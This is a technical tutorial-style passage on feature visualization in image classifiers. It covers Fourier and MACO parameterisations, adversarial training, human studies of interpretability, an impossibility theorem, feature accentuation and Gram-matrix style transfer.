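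Take an objective with just two coefficients, *c*₁ for a coarse wave and *c*₃₂ for a fine one:

*a* = *c*₁² + *c*₃₂² − ½(*c*₁⁴ + *c*₃₂⁴) − 3*c*₁²*c*₃₂².

Each wave alone increases the activation, but the last term makes them interfere. If both coefficients are positive, the activation has two local maxima, a purely coarse image at (1, 0) and a purely fine one at (0, 1), each with an activation of 0.5. Suppose the start image is (0.1, 0.2), so the fine wave is slightly larger. Small plain gradient steps on *c*₁ and *c*₃₂ keep it larger and end at (0, 1). If the steps are taken on *z*₃₂ instead of *c*₃₂, with *c*₃₂ = *z*₃₂/32, the fine wave hardly changes while the coarse one grows. Once the coarse wave is large enough, the interference makes the fine wave shrink, and the run ends at (1, 0).

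Something similar probably happens in a real network. The coarse layout forms first, and the later gradients add detail that suits it.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from reaching a different image and how much from converging faster. *Feature Visualization* found that the results of ordinary gradient descent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it might eventually have produced similar images. But the Fourier parameterisation seemed to reduce high frequencies even without another regulariser. It cannot prevent them altogether, because a gradient that consistently favours a fine pattern will eventually produce it. The parameterisation also helps with style transfer in some networks.

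### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combined colour decorrelation, the Fourier parameterisation and random transformations. It ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 and applied these transformations in order at every step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
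4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

This recipe worked well on GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier that *Feature Visualization* studied, and became the standard baseline. According to *Note on Feature Visualization*, Lucent, a PyTorch version of the code, kept Adam's learning rate at 0.05 but by default ran 512 steps on a 128-pixel image. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) still used much of the recipe. It ran 2,048 steps with scaled Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours, and added random pixel noise that faded to zero over the run.

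The recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used its parameterisation to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, unlike images made for older networks such as VGG. Adding more transformations did not solve the problem. Fel and colleagues suggest that in very deep networks the 1/*f* scaling is too weak to suppress the high frequencies.

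### MACO

Fel and colleagues' alternative, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), prevents the high frequencies from growing. It represents each Fourier coefficient as *re*^(*iφ*), where *r* is the magnitude and *φ* the phase, fixes every *r* at its average over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases. This halves the number of parameters and removes the need to choose a penalty strength. Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with psychophysics experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

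A run starts with random phases. At each step, the program combines the phases with the fixed magnitudes, converts the result into an image, takes a random crop that covers about a quarter of it on average, and adds a little uniform noise. It then adjusts the phases along the gradient of the activation. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps. In their pseudo-code, the program also adds up the size of the gradient at every pixel over the whole run and uses the total to make unimportant parts of the final image transparent.

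They compared MACO with the 2017 method on two vision transformers and a ResNet, using 500 class images per network. By their measures, MACO's images were closer to real photographs on all three networks. Six other classifiers assigned 48 to 97 percent of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the 2017 method. In a study with 174 participants, people looked at optimised images for a class and then judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate that class more. MACO's images improved their judgements, while the 2017 method's images were not significantly better than no images.

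Later tests were less favourable. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO often filled the image with repeated patterns. They also checked whether each network assigned its own optimised images to the intended class:

| Network | 2017 Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
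| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 90% |

A network can misclassify an image made to maximise its score for a class, because maximising one class score does not keep the others low. Görgün and colleagues observed that the images contained irrelevant features which favoured other classes.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' results, in which other classifiers recognised at least 82 percent of the MACO images made from a ResNet. The two studies used different networks and settings, and Görgün and colleagues' images were 224 pixels wide, while Fel and colleagues' were 512. Each team was also comparing its own method with a rival one. At the least, MACO's performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

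VITAL scores higher partly because it optimises the image to match the distribution of activations that real photographs of the target produce in several layers, rather than to maximise an activation. This discourages repetition, because a repeated pattern produces more high activations than a photograph normally would. In a study with 58 participants, people found VITAL's images clearly easier to interpret than MACO's. However, the reference photographs, like dataset examples, also show things that are irrelevant to the unit. To reduce this problem, Görgün and colleagues weight the activations by their estimated relevance to the target.

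A more basic limitation is that MACO cannot produce regular stripes across a whole image, even if they are exactly what a unit responds to, because such stripes concentrate most of the image's energy in a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing some of a network's features, including spurious ones, may require images with unnatural spectra.

### Training the network to resist small changes

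All the remedies so far leave the network as it is. Adversarial training changes the network, by training it on altered images chosen to cause as much error as possible. If *L* is the loss, *θ* the weights, *x* a training image, *y* its label and *δ* a change to the image, the training objective is

min over *θ* of the average of [max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)].

For each training image, the program first takes several gradient steps on the pixels to find a change *δ* that increases the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), with seven steps and *ε* = 3. A change of length 3, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, alters each value by about 0.008.

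They then maximised individual activations in the layer just before the classifier's output, with no penalty, random transformation or special parameterisation. The images showed recognisable features, and maximising a given activation produced the same concept from different start images. Photographs that strongly activated the same units showed these concepts too. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the same procedure mostly produced images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the start image.

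A simple example suggests why the gradients become cleaner. Suppose a network's score is *s* + 3*n*, where *s* measures a feature that distinguishes the classes and *n* measures a fine pattern that never occurs in photographs. In ordinary training, the error does not depend on the weight of 3, because *n* is always zero in the training images. In adversarial training, the altered images contain the pattern, and the easiest way to reduce the error is to lower its weight towards zero. The gradient with respect to (*s*, *n*) then changes from (1, 3) to nearly (1, 0), so following it adds the feature and very little of the noise.

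In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) generalise this argument. They treat natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. They prove that a network's gradients lie mostly along this surface if and only if the network is especially insensitive to very small random changes that move an image off it. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes.

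Their proofs don't establish that adversarial training produces such a network, because adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction. For that they rely on experiments, in which this kind of robustness correlated well with how closely a classifier's gradients resembled those of a generative model. They also distinguish weak, well-aligned and excessive robustness, so increasing robustness doesn't always help.

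Adversarial training considerably reduces accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 57.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network. On adversarially altered images, its accuracy was 35.2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the standard network.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that regularisers make it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the prior, and that adversarial training avoids this. That is true if the adversarially trained, or robust, network is the one under study, but its images are not a reliable guide to an ordinary network with the same architecture, which keeps the fragile features that adversarial training removes. Understanding an ordinary network therefore still requires a prior on the image. A robust network is an option when the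 main aim is to produce recognisable pictures.

### Choosing a remedy

There are two other remedies. Starting with a small image and enlarging it in stages helps with large-scale structure. Using a learned prior gives the most realistic images but makes it harder to tell what the network contributed. The table below lists common problems with optimised images.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
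|---|---|---|
| Speckle or a checkerboard across the image | Strided convolution or max-pooling, with pixels as parameters | Fourier parameterisation and random shifts |
| Activation collapses when the image moves by a pixel | A pattern aligned with the network's sampling grid | Random shifts, then small rotations and scalings |
| Isolated bright or dark pixels | Total variation with *β* = 1 in a network that subsamples | A slightly higher *β*, or random shifts |
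| Washed-out edges | Too much blurring, or total variation with *β* = 2 | A weaker penalty, a bilateral filter or the Fourier parameterisation |
| Garish colour contrasts | Separate steps for red, green and blue | Colour decorrelation |
| Odd patterns along the border | Filters running over the edge of the image | Padding before the transformations and cropping afterwards |
| A clear layout with little fine detail | Too few steps for the high frequencies to develop | More steps, or a weaker scaling than 1/*f* |
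| Fine noise in a deep network despite the 2017 recipe | 1/*f* scaling too weak to hold back high frequencies | MACO |
| The same motif repeated everywhere | Normal for a channel objective; otherwise common with Fourier methods and MACO on newer networks | A single-neuron objective, a transparency map or VITAL |
| High activation but no recognisable content after all of these | An adversarial direction in the network itself | An adversarially trained network, if studying a different network is acceptable |

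## Checking what a feature visualization says about the network

A clear, noise-free visualization can still mislead a researcher about the unit it came from. The researcher has three things to check: whether the image activates the unit, whether people can interpret it, and whether it explains the unit's response to natural images. An image can pass one check and fail another. For example, adversarial noise activates a unit strongly, but people can't interpret it. A realistic picture of a cow in a field may activate a unit and be easy to interpret, yet suggest the wrong explanation if the unit responds only to grass.

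### Measuring the activation

The activation is easy to check. A program runs the finished image through the network, without the random shifts and rotations used during optimisation, and compares the unit's activation with its activations on a large set of photographs. The comparison is necessary because an activation of 10 may be exceptional for one unit and ordinary for another.

Optimised images usually pass this check easily. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that visualizations activated units in a ResNet-50 much more strongly than photographs did. The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualization did. A very high activation is also a reason for caution, because it means the unit is responding to something unlike its normal inputs. For a class score, the predicted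 class is worth checking too, because Görgün and colleagues found that networks often assigned Fourier and MACO images to the wrong class.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Measuring whether people can interpret an image is harder, because they may wrongly believe they understand it. In most studies, participants therefore use the image to predict something about the unit.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could use reference images to predict which photographs activate a channel in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that produced very low activations. The participant then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel.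 The reference images were either all photographs or all optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimised images and 92 percent with photographs, and did little better than chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72 percent with optimised images and 91 percent with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65 percent for an optimised image and 73 percent for a photograph. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels chosen for their clear visualizations were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference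 was not significant.

So optimised images help people predict a channel's behaviour, but photographs help more. The comparison may favour photographs unfairly, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. But their task doesn't test the main advantage claimed for optimisation, that it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still choose the right photograph most of the time.

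### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that advantage. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel in InceptionV1, made two copies of each, and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. To do this reliably, they needed to know which part of the photograph activated the channel.

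Fifty crowd workers completed the task in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers completed all five as experts. Zimmermann and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66% | 70% |
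| None | 60% | 62% |

Crowd workers did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but the gain was small, and no kind was significantly better than another. Two simple rules that use no information about the channel each gave an accuracy of 63 percent: always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, and always choosing the copy in which the square hid an area of lower contrast.

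The task may underestimate what people learned from the reference images. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly what the channel responds to, and the two copies sometimes produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. But these limits applied to all conditions, and the optimised images showed no special advantage in any comparison.

### Larger and newer networks

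Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and each unit may have to represent fewer things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the earlier task of choosing between two photographs. They compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers.

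None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for all of them. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network, though they helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one.

The scores for optimised images partly reflect how well the optimisation method suits each network. Researchers had tuned the method mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could adjust only its most important settings for the other networks. This problem doesn't affect the scores for photographs, which didn't improve with scale either.

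In the main experiment, the two test photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task harder by using slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. A visualization may therefore help people recognise the few photographs that activate a unit most, but give them little information about how it responds to the rest.

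In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little or no information about what activates it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Participants could still reject an answer by working out what the unit does not respond to.

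Because this baseline differs between networks, their raw scores are not comparable. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80 percent, but the transformer exceeded its new baseline by about 27 points and the ResNet-50 by about 23. The flaw probably does not explain why photographs were more helpful than optimised images. Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when participants saw only strongly activating references, with no low-activation examples to help them eliminate an answer.

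Colin and colleagues asked participants either to click where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or to describe the feature in words, instead of choosing between two photographs. They analysed responses from 377 people to features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicking was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and ranged from 71 to about 80 for four newer general-purpose models of a similar size. Participants saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the optimised image.

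Participants in the study who described features also reported how confident they were. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicking. Confidence is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood a visualization.

Some features may be hard to describe however good the image is. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that features in the middle layers were generally harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. Some represented the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Better images can help with other features, and people found VITAL's images easier to interpret than MACO's. But an easily interpreted image may still activate the unit differently than photographs do.

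### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a sanity check for this last possibility. If a visualization explains how a network recognises cats, it should produce activations similar to those of cat photographs in the layers leading up to the "cat" unit. The researchers tested class units in the last layer of InceptionV1, because it is clear what each of these units should respond to.

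They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of two images and averaged it over many pairs of three kinds:

- two photographs of the same class (*s*ₛₐₘₑ)
- two photographs of different classes (*s*_diff)
- a visualization of a class and a photograph of that class (*s*_vis)

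They then rescaled the similarity so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes:

similarity = (*s*_vis − *s*_diff) / (*s*ₛₐₘₑ − *s*_diff).

For example, if a layer's three correlations were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, in the order listed, the rescaled similarity would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of flowers or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same overall result.

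The divergence continued into middle layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good visualization should resemble photographs. Some divergence in early layers would be harmless, because a visualization can show the right object even if its colours and edges differ from those in a photograph.

The visualizations might have failed merely because they were unfamiliar. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other collections, including one with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result.

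Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for the case they tested, but it comes from ten class units in one network and one visualization method. Their measure compares activations position by position, so a visualization with several cats in unusual places could score poorly even if it activated the right channels, though photographs of cats vary in layout too. Averaging each channel over positions before calculating the correlation would help to distinguish a difference in layout from a difference in which channels are active.

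Even a visualization that passes the check can be misinterpreted. In the example of the unit that responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a field would produce activations much like those produced by real photographs of cows, so the check would not reveal the mistake. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to change its visualizations completely with little effect on its accuracy.

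### An impossibility theorem

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even a perfect optimiser could not guarantee reliable visualizations without further knowledge of the network.

The theorem treats a unit as a function *f* that maps images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to activations between 0 and 1. It assumes that visualization finds an image with the highest possible activation, *f*ₘₐₓ, and one with the lowest, *f*ₘᵢₙ. A "decoder" is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses these two images and their activations to predict the unit's activation for any other image. A decoder that always predicts the midpoint between *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ is never wrong by more than half the range, (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2.

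According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every function *f*, there is another function *f*′ with the same visualization for which

the largest error over all images ≥ (*f*′ₘₐₓ − *f*′ₘᵢₙ)/2.

This holds when we know only that *f* is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way by minimising average error. It also holds for functions made of linear pieces and for functions that only rise or only fall. A second theorem shows that a decoder cannot reliably predict even whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

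The proof needs only simple functions. Suppose an image has one pixel, and the visualization gives a minimum of 0 at pixel value 0 and a maximum of 1 at pixel value 1. One function that fits this stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Another rises steadily to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays there. At pixel value 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

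If a one-pixel function is known to be a straight line, its two extremes determine it completely. With two pixels, the extremes may not determine the function even if it is known to be linear. The units 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1 both have a maximum of 2 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −1 at (0, 1). For the image (1, 1), however, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint of 0.5.

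Fixing the length of the image vector, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, can resolve this ambiguity. The best images for the two units then point in different directions, (2, −1) and (1, −2), which show the proportions of each unit's weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation can similarly make linear functions recoverable.

A known limit on how quickly the activation can change as the image changes may also help, because if the limit is strict enough, images close to the maximum must have high activations. Networks designed to have nearly linear units or such a strict limit could have more reliable visualizations.

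The evidence that linearity helps people in practice is only preliminary. Across 84 units in InceptionV1, people were more accurate when the gradient changed direction less over the first few optimisation steps (correlation −0.36). A measure of how far the whole optimisation path departed from a straight line had almost no correlation with accuracy.

The theorem is compatible with the human experiments, in which people did better than chance, because it rules out a guarantee for every possible unit but still allows predictions to succeed on particular units. Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces units for which the predictions fail. The theorem also assumes that the decoder is given only the extremes of the unit's response. The same argument applies when a researcher looks only at the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, but a researcher can also measure the unit's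 response to many other images.

### Visualizations as hypotheses

The best defence of feature visualization is that it suggests hypotheses that other tests can settle. *Feature Visualization* described the method as one building block to combine with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and say they do not consider visualizations useless.

This defence fits the evidence well. An optimised image can point a researcher to something they would overlook in photographs, as with the transformer unit that responded to gravel rather than the lizard on it. Such suggestions can sometimes be wrong without doing much harm, provided the next test can expose the error. The defence fails if the researcher merely looks for photographs that fit the image, because a vague hypothesis such as "animals" or "texture" will fit many photographs.

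### A checking procedure

Suppose the first optimised image of a channel looks like a dog's head. The following procedure tests whether the channel responds to dogs' heads, fur or something else.

1. **Optimise from several seeds.** Make perhaps ten images from different random starts and measure the activation of each. Keep all of them, not only the clearest. If some show fur without a head, the head is probably unnecessary. Similar images are weaker evidence, because different starts often lead to similar local maxima. Adding a term that rewards differences between the images can reveal alternatives.

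2. **Test natural examples across the activation range.** Write down the hypothesis before looking at them. Then take photographs from the top of the range, around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and from the middle. Hide the activations and predict which photograph in each pair has the higher one. Photographs of fur with low activations count against the hypothesis, as do photographs without fur that have high ones. Looking beyond the maximum is also the idea behind Zhou and colleagues' distributional account of visualization.

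3. **Compare the activations in earlier layers.** For a class unit, use the sanity check described above. A hidden unit has no class, but the photographs that activate it most can take the place of the same-class photographs, and random photographs can take the place of the others. Check only the layers before the unit. The largest layer of InceptionV1 has 802,816 activations, so it is sensible to compare a sample of image pairs. Cosine similarity is much faster to calculate than rank correlation.

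4. **Intervene on an image.** Cover the fur in a photograph, then cover an equally large area elsewhere, and compare the changes in activation. Replacing the fur with smooth skin while keeping the shape of the head is a more specific test. So is adding fur to an object that normally has none. If the channel responds to fur, the first edit should lower the activation and the second should raise it.

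If the hypothesis fails, the researcher needs to test the revised version on new photographs, because they may have fitted it to the old ones. It also helps if someone else makes the predictions after seeing only the visualization. Borowski and colleagues' results suggest that this person does not need to be an expert.

### Accentuating a real photograph

Feature accentuation offers a way to find out what to change in a photograph. It starts from the photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this by maximising

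*a*(*τ*(*x*)) − *λ*‖*h*(*τ*(*x*)) − *h*(*τ*(*x*₀))‖.

Here *x*₀ is the original photograph, *x* is the changed image, *τ* is a random crop with a little added noise, and *h* gives the activations in one layer of the network. The program applies the same crop to both images. The first term increases the unit's activation, and the second penalises changes to the activations in the chosen layer. New patterns appear all over the image if *λ* is too small, and the photograph hardly changes if *λ* is too large.

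The layer in which the difference is measured also matters. Penalising changes in the pixels themselves tends to spread faint patterns across the whole image. Suppose one image is uniformly dark grey, another is a slightly lighter grey, and a third has alternating stripes of the two. The striped image differs from each plain image in only half its pixels, so measured by pixels it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. But edge detectors in the network's early layers respond strongly to the stripes, so measuring the difference in an early layer discourages such patterns and keeps the changes near the parts that matter. Measuring it in a late layer allows the image to become distorted.

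*Feature Accentuation* applied the method to 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, increasing the score for each photograph's own class. The modified images' activations correlated more strongly with those of other photographs in the class than the original photographs' activations correlated with one another. The correlations were much weaker for ordinary visualizations. This is encouraging, but the method has a built-in advantage because it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from it.

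Accentuation can produce a hypothesis, as the examples show. InceptionV1 classified one photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating the "truck" score suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. Covering the curtain and measuring the score again would test this hypothesis. A rise in the score during accentuation would not test it, because the program changes the image to raise the score.

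Accentuation can also add a feature that the original image lacked. When *Feature Accentuation* increased the "school bus" score for a photograph of an iguana, the image changed substantially, although the network had not associated the iguana with a school bus. Conversely, an image that already shows the feature very clearly may hardly change. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing the changes only where a separate attribution map indicates that the original photograph activated the unit. The map's strength has to be scaled against many photographs, because scaling each map separately can make a trivial response look important.

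In a test covering 50 InceptionV1 units, about 100 people per condition tried to predict which of two image crops would activate a unit. The test used photographs that activated the unit strongly but that the network represented differently from the unit's top example. Accuracy was 50.3 percent with no explanation, 55.9 percent with the top example and 58.4 percent with an accentuated version of the photograph being tested. *Feature Accentuation* reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuation, but the advantage was small. The test did not include ordinary feature visualizations.

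## Matching the content of one image and the style of another

Feature accentuation keeps an image close to a photograph by penalising changes in a layer's activations. Neural style transfer also compares activations, but it uses two existing pictures and doesn't maximise a unit's activation. The content loss compares the new image's activations with a photograph's at each position. The style loss compares the new image with a painting, or any other picture, using statistics of the activations that ignore position. The method combines a way of reconstructing images from a network's activations with a way of synthesising textures, as Gatys, Ecker and Bethge explain in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2016 conference version of their preprint.

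### Reconstructing an image from its activations

In representation inversion, a program records the activations that a photograph *p* produces in one layer, then searches for another image *x* that produces the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from noise and minimised

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*p*)‖² / ‖*h*(*p*)‖² + *λR*(*x*),

where *h* gives the layer's activations and *λR*(*x*) is the weighted image prior. They did this for 100 ImageNet photographs and every layer of a close copy of AlexNet.

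Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable copies of the photographs, though blurrier for deeper layers. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, the deepest reconstructions contained several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. In the last layer, the activations for a reconstruction and its original differed on average by only 8.5 percent of the typical distance between those for two photographs, so the layer represents a reconstruction almost identically to its original.

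Gatys and colleagues use the same idea without an image prior. Let *F*ᵢₖ be the activation of channel *i* at position *k* for the new image, and *P*ᵢₖ the corresponding activation for the photograph. The content loss in that layer is

*L*_content = ½ Σᵢₖ (*F*ᵢₖ − *P*ᵢₖ)².

The derivative of the content loss with respect to an active neuron is *F*ᵢₖ − *P*ᵢₖ, so gradient descent pushes each activation *F*ᵢₖ towards its target *P*ᵢₖ in proportion to the gap. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero passes no gradient.

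The choice of layer determines what counts as content. VGG-19 has five blocks of convolutional layers with pooling between them, and conv4_2 is the second layer of the fourth block. Reconstructions from the first three blocks were almost perfect. Those from the fourth and fifth kept the objects and their arrangement but lost fine detail, so matching these later layers lets the fine detail change to fit a different style.

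### Describing a texture with a Gram matrix

A texture such as gravel or bark looks statistically much the same everywhere, so a description of it should ignore position. The vision researcher Béla Julesz had proposed that such statistics could define a texture completely, and later models measured carefully chosen statistics of simple filters. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the simple filters with the channels of VGG-19 and used a single kind of statistic, the Gram matrix:

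*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ.

Each entry is the product of the activations of channels *i* and *j*, summed over all positions. A diagonal entry, with *i* = *j*, measures how strongly one channel responds over the whole image. An off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two channels respond in the same places. If one channel detects blue and another detects swirls, their shared entry will be larger for a painting of blue swirls than for one with yellow swirls beside plain blue patches.

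Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the Gram matrix of the style image. If layer *l* has *N*ₗ channels and *M*ₗ positions (its height times its width), its contribution to the style loss is

*E*ₗ = 1/(4*N*ₗ²*M*ₗ²) Σᵢⱼ (*G*ᵢⱼ − *A*ᵢⱼ)².

The total style loss is a weighted sum over layers:

*L*_style = Σₗ *w*ₗ*E*ₗ.

Dividing by *M*ₗ² compensates for the image's size. If both images were tiled to twice their area, every Gram entry would roughly double and the squared differences would quadruple, but *E*ₗ would stay about the same. Dividing by *N*ₗ² averages over the matrix's entries.

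Other normalisations are also reasonable. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, divide by 4*N*ₗ²*M*ₗ instead. They show that for random, standardised activations, the expected squared difference grows in proportion to *M*ₗ rather than its square. For a 512 by 512 image, this raises the weight of VGG-19's first layer relative to conv5_1 by a factor of 256. Their argument applies to chance differences between two samples of the same texture, whereas the original normalisation is better suited to consistent differences between two styles.

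To synthesise a texture, a program starts from noise and minimises the style loss alone. Matching only the first layer produced images with little more structure than noise. Matching layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method sometimes failed on very regular patterns, such as brick walls. When the source was an ordinary photograph rather than a texture, the result kept small pieces of it but scrambled their arrangement. Style transfer adds the content loss to supply the missing arrangement.

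### Two channels and three positions

A tiny layer shows how the two losses differ. Suppose it has two channels and three positions, and that an image produces *F*₁ = (1, 0, 2) and *F*₂ = (0, 3, 1). The Gram entries are

- *G*₁₁ = 1² + 0² + 2² = 5
- *G*₁₂ = 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2
- *G*₂₂ = 0² + 3² + 1² = 10.

If this image serves as both the content target and the style target, two changes to the activations have quite different effects:

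| Change | *F*₁ | *F*₂ | *G*₁₁, *G*₁₂, *G*₂₂ | Content loss | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 1) | 5, 2, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the first two positions | (0, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 1) | 5, 2, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make channel 1 uniform | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | 3, 4, 10 | 1 | 0.083 |

Swapping two positions in both channels only changes the order of the products, so the Gram matrix and the style loss stay the same. The content loss is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/2 = 10.

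Making channel 1 uniform lowers *G*₁₁ by 2 and raises *G*₁₂ by 2. The off-diagonal entry appears twice in the matrix, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. With *N* = 2 and *M* = 3, the normalising factor is 4 × 4 × 9 = 144, and the style loss is 12/144, or about 0.083.

The gradient of the style loss with respect to the active neurons is (*G* − *A*)*F*/(*N*²*M*²). For channel 1, the uniform channel, this gives (−2, 4, 0)/36. A descent step raises channel 1 at the first position, where channel 2 is inactive, and lowers it at the second, where channel 2 is strongest. The two channels then coincide less, as they did in the original.

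### The whole procedure

The total loss is

*L*_total = *αL*_content + *βL*_style,

where *α* and *β* set the importance of content and style. (This *β* has nothing to do with the exponent in total variation.) Multiplying both weights by the same number does not change which image is best, so only the ratio *α*/*β* matters. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Resize the style image to the size of the photograph, so that the network measures both at comparable scales.
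2. Run the style image through the network once and store its Gram matrix *A* for each style layer.
3. Run the photograph through once and store its activations *P* in the content layer.
4. Start a new image *x* from white noise.
5. Run *x* through the network, compute its activations *F* and Gram matrices *G*, and calculate *L*_total.
6. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of *L*_total with respect to the pixels, update *x*, and return to step 5.

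In the small example with *β* = 1, a ratio of 0.001 gives a total loss of 0.01 for the image with swapped positions and 0.084 for the image with a uniform channel. At a ratio of 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.183, so the order reverses. The two losses are equal at a ratio of about 0.009.
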